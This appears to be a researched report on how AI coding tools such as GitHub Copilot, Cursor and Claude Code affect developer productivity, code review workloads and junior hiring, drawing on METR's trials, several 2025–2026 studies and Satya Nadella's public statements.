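| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 76 minutes |
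| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The measured result adjusts for the AI tasks, which happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Without that adjustment, the difference would have been 34 percent. The developers recorded their own times for each task, but the researchers also had screen recordings, and other ways of measuring the time gave a similar slowdown.

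In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. When they could use AI, they wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take. Measured in lines of code, their productivity would have appeared to improve greatly even though the tasks were taking longer.

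The gap between 20 percent less time and 19 percent more is strong evidence against relying on developers' impressions. The participants' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they did not have a poor sense of time in general. But a developer never sees how long the same task would take both with and without AI, and some participants said that AI made the work less effortful, which is easy to mistake for speed. Copilot users in the 2022 web-server experiment instead underestimated their gain, so subtracting a fixed amount from survey answers would not reliably correct them.

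It is much less certain how far the slowdown itself generalizes. Simon Willison, in a commentary of the same title, points out that a quarter of the participants got faster and that 56 percent had never used Cursor. He suspects that the trial mostly measured how much learning a new tool slows developers down. Nate Rush replied that participants in earlier studies that found a speedup were no more practiced with their tools. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours' experience did work faster with AI, but I don't think one person can settle the matter.

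The trial is indirect evidence about Copilot. It is relevant because Cursor grew out of VS Code, Microsoft's own editor, and Copilot's agent mode does a similar job. But the models, the software around them and the developers' familiarity with the tools affect the outcome. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, which left the AI less to contribute, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools have changed a lot since then, and METR's 2026 follow-up concluded that developers were probably getting a bigger speedup.

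METR also reported early results from agents working alone on several of the same projects. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change correctly, but they usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules, so someone else would have had to finish the work.

### Who reviews and maintains the code

Two studies examine what happens to AI-assisted code after it is written. Neither covers autonomous agents, but both are relevant to having AI write code and people check it.

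*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines Copilot's effect on 2,755 open-source projects owned by Microsoft. GitHub's 2021 preview of Copilot officially supported only Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go, so the researchers, from Tilburg University, compared projects in those languages with projects in others, such as Java and C++, from a year before the preview began to a year after. If commits rose by 10 percent in the first group and 6 percent in the second, for example, they would attribute the 4-point difference to Copilot. This method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without Copilot.

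Projects in the supported languages added 17.7 percent more lines of code than the comparison group, but had only 4.3 percent more pull requests. Contributors made 2.4 percent more follow-up commits for the same number of pull requests before the projects accepted or rejected them. Xu and colleagues treat this rework as a sign of lower initial quality. The effect is small, and it might also mean that reviewers had become more demanding.

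The division of work changed more. Commits rose by 43.5 percent among the least active quarter of contributors. Among the most active quarter, who do most of the reviewing, commits fell by 19 percent and reviews rose by 6.5 percent, or about ten more pull requests per person each year. The paper's title is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports, because reviewing is productive work too. The researchers also could not see who used Copilot. Still, the pattern is consistent with a tool that makes code easier to write but no easier to check, and agents would probably intensify it.

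Borg and colleagues found no such warning sign in a controlled experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. About half added a feature to a small Java web application, 39 with AI (most often Copilot) and 37 without. Each of the others then extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without using AI. If AI had made the code harder to understand, the solutions written with it should have taken longer to extend.

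The median time was 136 minutes for code that came from AI users and 173 minutes for the rest. Chance could easily explain the difference, since the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Measures of code quality did not differ significantly either. The second phase had only 75 people, against a target of 128, which gave the experiment just a 17 percent chance of detecting a small effect. The results make a drastic loss of maintainability unlikely for code of this kind, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

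The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues measured the work of getting a contribution accepted into a busy project, while Borg and colleagues measured the work of extending a small program that already passed its tests. Careful review may well be what keeps AI-assisted code maintainable. In that case, the work of reviewing falls first on experienced developers, and the share of code that AI writes does not measure it.

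## More code, fewer extra releases, and Nadella's reassessment, 2026

In January 2026, Nadella told investors that GitHub Copilot had 4.7 million paid subscribers, 75 percent more than a year before, which implies about 2.7 million in January 2025 (4.7 / 1.75). The 2026 figure also suggests that fewer than one in five of the 26 million "subs" he had mentioned in November were paying. In April he said nearly 140,000 organisations were using Copilot, up from 77,000 in July 2024.

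Activity on GitHub grew too. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub launches Copilot Fusion as agents start 40% of pull requests* that by October, agents were starting 40 percent of pull requests and developers had pushed (uploaded) code 17.9 billion times that year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. More code does not necessarily mean more finished software, and in 2026 researchers could for the first time measure some of the difference between the two.

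### From seats to credits

Microsoft had sold Copilot at a fixed price per developer. That pricing suits code completion, where each suggestion is short and cheap to produce. An agent calls the model many times for each task, so a developer who keeps several agents running can cost far more to serve than a colleague on the same plan.

On October 28, at its Universe conference, GitHub began letting customers of GitHub Enterprise, its platform for large organisations, use every Copilot feature without a separate subscription, paying only for the AI credits they use. Customers already on a Copilot plan can keep it or switch. As they switch, the number of paid subscribers will become a less accurate measure of Copilot's size.

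GitHub also launched Copilot Fusion, which chooses a model or mix of models for each step of a task. It might give a file search to a cheap model and the design of a change to an expensive one. Jay Parikh, a Microsoft executive vice president, wrote that the Fusion Max version scored within two points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 Max on an independent index of coding agents, at half the cost and with 40 percent less time per task. Constantin reports that Nadella wrote on LinkedIn that Fusion offered frontier-level quality "40% faster" and at up to 77 percent lower cost.

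If both men meant the same measurement, Nadella repeated the mistake in GitHub's old "55% faster" slogan of treating time saved as an equal gain in speed. Taking 40 percent less time means working 67 percent faster. His cost claim was more generous than Parikh's, since "up to 77%" presumably describes the best case. Both men's claims compare Copilot with a rival's model, and neither measures how much more a developer gets done.

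### The same engineers in different weeks

In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026), Microsoft employees Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill tried to measure that by following 16,223 engineers in the company's Cloud+AI organisation for 43 weeks, from February to December 2025. They argue that a randomized trial was no longer practical because taking Copilot away from people who rely on it would measure the effect of losing a tool. Instead, they compared each engineer's heavy-use weeks with the same person's weeks without Copilot, which controls for lasting differences in skill, role and team.

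They measured use by counting suggestions, prompts and acceptances, and divided the weeks with any use into three groups of about equal size. Their statistical model controls for the time an engineer spent in code editors and web browsers, and for events that affected everyone in a given week.

| Copilot interactions in the week | Share of weeks | Change in completed pull requests |
|---|---|---|
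| None | 32.5% | (baseline) |
| 1–41 | 22.6% | +21.0% |
| 42–164 | 22.5% | +39.4% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +40.5% |

An engineer who completes five pull requests in a week without Copilot would complete about seven in a week of heavy use with the same coding hours. The full effect could be larger if Copilot also frees up hours, because the comparison doesn't count them.

The result assumes that, after these adjustments, nothing else that changes an engineer's output in a given week also changes how much she uses Copilot. The data cannot confirm this. For example, the web-shop developer might spend one week adding routine product pages and the next hunting an intermittent payment bug. She spends the same amount of time in the editor both weeks. In the first week she types a lot, Copilot offers many suggestions, and she opens six pull requests. In the second she mostly reads code and opens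 one. The model would attribute the difference in pull requests to Copilot, even though it came from the type of work she was doing.

Heilman and colleagues ran seven checks on rival explanations. Heavy use of Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word or Teams was not associated with more pull requests, so general enthusiasm for AI is unlikely to explain the result. An engineer's Copilot use barely predicted her teammates' output, which is evidence against shared deadlines as the cause. The increase was largest, at 70 percent, for pull requests touching seven or more files, so engineers were probably not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. These are good checks, but the researchers acknowledge that easier work remains a possible explanation. Copilot also displays suggestions automatically while people type, so the number of suggestions partly reflects how much new code the week's task required.

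The 40.5 percent is therefore less reliable than the 26 percent from the earlier randomized trials at three companies, although those trials were imprecise. The baseline row also shows that engineers did not use Copilot in about a third of their working weeks, even after Heilman and colleagues had excluded those who never used it. Some were probably using other AI tools, or Copilot's command-line version, which the study did not count.

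### Why commits grow faster than releases

Completed pull requests don't measure how much software reaches customers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the gain through later stages of development, combining public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal usage data for more than 100,000 developers. Demirer and Musolff had also worked on the three-company trials.

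They used data on Copilot, Claude and OpenAI's Codex to study code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. The table gives the estimated output of a developer who has adopted all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them.

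| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rise by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. Code completion alone raises commits by about 40 percent, so most of the gain in commits comes from agents.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model of bottlenecks, in which each stage of production combines material from the previous stage with effort at the current one. A reviewer needs code to review, but doubling the code does not double her hours. How much output rises depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, extra code largely makes up for scarce review, but when it is near 0, the scarcer input limits output. The researchers' estimates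 fit a σ of 0.25, which is close to the second case.

If AI multiplies the material entering a stage by A while human effort stays fixed, the stage's output is multiplied by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

The weight θ describes how strongly the stage depends on incoming material. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. Purely as an illustration, give the two inputs equal weight, so that θ = 0.5:

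- Doubling the code (A = 2) gives (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.21, or 21 percent more output.
- Ten times the code (A = 10) gives (0.5 × 1/1000 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.26, or 26 percent more.

Unlimited code would also increase output by about 26 percent, so at this point a better code generator would add almost nothing to the team's output. Doubling review capacity as well would double output. The calculation holds effort fixed, but in practice developers can spend some of the time they save on writing code on reviewing it.

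Releases are an imperfect measure of finished software. If commits rise to 2.8 times their old level and releases to 1.3 times, each release contains roughly twice as many commits, and some of those releases may be better. Many web services also update continuously without publishing numbered versions. Adoption of the tools was also not random. A developer may try an agent because she is about to start a big project, and matching on past activity only partly corrects for this.

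New apps have become more common since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, with little change on the software site SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four. The data don't show whether this is because the additional apps are poor or because people need longer to find them. They also leave out software that companies make for their own use, which is much of what Copilot's business customers write.

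### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and Claude Code, so the study is more relevant to Nadella's general claim about AI than to Copilot. The company set no limit on AI spending and encouraged experiments, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

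The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Little changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when she started using AI and kept growing as she used it more.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes made up a larger share of the total, which suggests that developers weren't meeting the target only on paper. It is harder to say how much of the doubling AI caused. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, is 1.46 times the old output. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that builds up over time.

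Much of the strain fell on code review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People commented less often when they did review. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed near half.

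The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is reassuring, since a large increase in broken code should have raised it. But developers revert a change only when they notice a fault and trace it to that change, so the measure misses slow deterioration. The study also has no data on outages.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. Costs like these help explain why GitHub would rather charge by use.

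### METR's second trial

Randomized evidence on agents might have settled some of this, but it has become hard to collect. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up to its trial from earlier that year, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, where AI made tasks take 19 percent longer. In the follow-up, these ten took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less (confidence interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

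METR concluded that it could not rely on these figures. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them by hand. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. Task times also became hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

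METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much more. Developers' reluctance to work without an AI tool is also weak evidence that it makes them faster, since participants in the first trial believed they were faster when they were slower. METR has since been redesigning the study.

### Claude Code and the cost of checking

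On November 16, the engineer and writer Gergely Orosz released an interview with Nadella on his podcast, *The Pragmatic Engineer*. Orosz asked why Microsoft, which already owned Copilot and the VS Code editor, had nothing ready to compete with Claude Code when it came out in 2025. Nadella replied that Copilot had started with code completion and that Microsoft had later caught up with Cursor's agent mode. Then, he said, Anthropic's model "truly made the CLI [command line] the form factor". He said the code editor "kind of faded away" within about six months (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella says Claude Code caught Microsoft off guard*).

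The company studied by He and colleagues fits this account. It introduced Claude Code around July 2025 and had dropped Cursor by February 2026. Microsoft's command-line version of Copilot was not generally available for most of 2025.

Nadella concluded that products have to change form quickly when models improve in sudden jumps, and that building them is "unforgiving". "Don't be in love with what you built", he added. A year earlier, he had told Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft had no birthright to this market. Now he was describing a specific change that Microsoft had been slow to meet. He still thinks the editor could return as developers build small decision-making models into their software.

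He also changed his view of what is hard about software development. In 2021 he had promoted Copilot because it helped people write code faster. According to Huxiu's *微软CEO 纳德拉深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the interview, he now considers checking code the hard part, increasingly so as code becomes easier to produce. He recommended automated tests, clear specifications, and review by a model from a different family than the one that wrote the code, so that the company does not take on one family's flaws.

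The bottleneck model supports the first point almost exactly, and the doubling of each reviewer's load at He's company is a practical example. Heilman and colleagues found a smaller sign of it in heavy-use weeks, when engineers completed more of their own pull requests and also reviewed more of their colleagues'. Microsoft has a commercial reason to emphasize checking, since it sells automated review through Copilot.

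None of the three studies tests his remedy. Using a different model family is sensible, because models with similar training may miss the same errors. If an agent assumes that every product has at least one rating, a similar model might well overlook products with none. But someone still has to decide what the shop should display for those products, and a reviewing model can only check the code against that decision.

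Nadella was also cautious about older software such as Windows, where engineers are setting up agents to repair security flaws but must fit each repair into the existing build and test system. At the company in He's study, adopting AI was associated with 44 percent more pull requests in code begun since 2022, and with a statistically insignificant 12 percent more in older code. This is a reason for caution about the example Nadella gave two days later at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit. He praised the team behind Cowork, an agent for Microsoft's office apps, whose 11 developers direct agents that do most of the work. "They build a software factory that builds the product", he said, as Arshad (2026) reports in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*. A small team with a new product has few of the constraints that the Windows team faces.

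### Fewer junior hires

In autumn 2025, Nadella predicted that Microsoft would "grow our headcount" with "a lot more leverage" from AI, according to Sharma's *Microsoft to grow headcount 'with leverage' post-AI layoffs, says Nadella*. Instead, full-time staff fell by about 5,000 over the financial year to about 223,000, while revenue rose 18 percent, according to Huxiu's *大厂的应届生名额，正在先让给AI 预算* (2026). In October 2026, Microsoft offered voluntary exits to about 60,000 employees, though it expected fewer than 5 percent to accept. Nadella told Orosz he still wanted the workforce to grow, but "configured in different ways", and did not rule out layoffs.

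Nadella's position on hiring graduates also shifted. In January, he said he still believed in campus hiring because AI could mentor newcomers. In November, he acknowledged that Microsoft had slowed graduate hiring while it found the right places for existing staff. He said companies built around AI start with one person and an AI budget, then add a second person once the first has used up the budget. He expected every company to move in that direction. According to Huxiu, he also thought it was too early to call the drop in junior hiring a long-term trend.

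Copilot itself seems to have contributed to the drop. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub; Dillon works at Microsoft Research. Large firms tend to buy new software when existing contracts come up for review, and GitHub had set the review dates before it launched Copilot for enterprises in January 2023. Firms with early reviews therefore adopted Copilot sooner for reasons largely unrelated to their hiring plans.

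A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still awaiting review, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. For firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, this implies a 29 percent fall in quarterly technical hiring, from about 55 people to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent. Firms hired as many experienced software engineers as before, but chose people with more experience and more advanced degrees. Departures did not increase.

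The study runs to mid-2025, so it mostly captures code completion and chat. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to a wider contraction unrelated to Copilot. Their result still casts some doubt on the hope Peng and colleagues expressed in 2023 that such tools would help people start software careers. A tool that helps junior developers more than senior ones can still make employers less inclined to hire juniors if it does much of the work they would have started on.

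Nadella told the OMR Podcast in March that "anyone can be a software developer", but added that skills and experience still matter, according to ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says 'anyone can be a software developer'*. A shop owner with no training can now ask an agent for a page that shows average ratings, but an experienced developer is more likely to ask what the page does when there are no ratings. Developers have usually learned to ask such questions in the junior jobs that firms are now cutting. Microsoft is working with Carnegie Mellon University on training for junior developers. *What will new developers do when AI writes the code?* (Jaloza, 2026) presents this work as a bet that they will become senior engineers.
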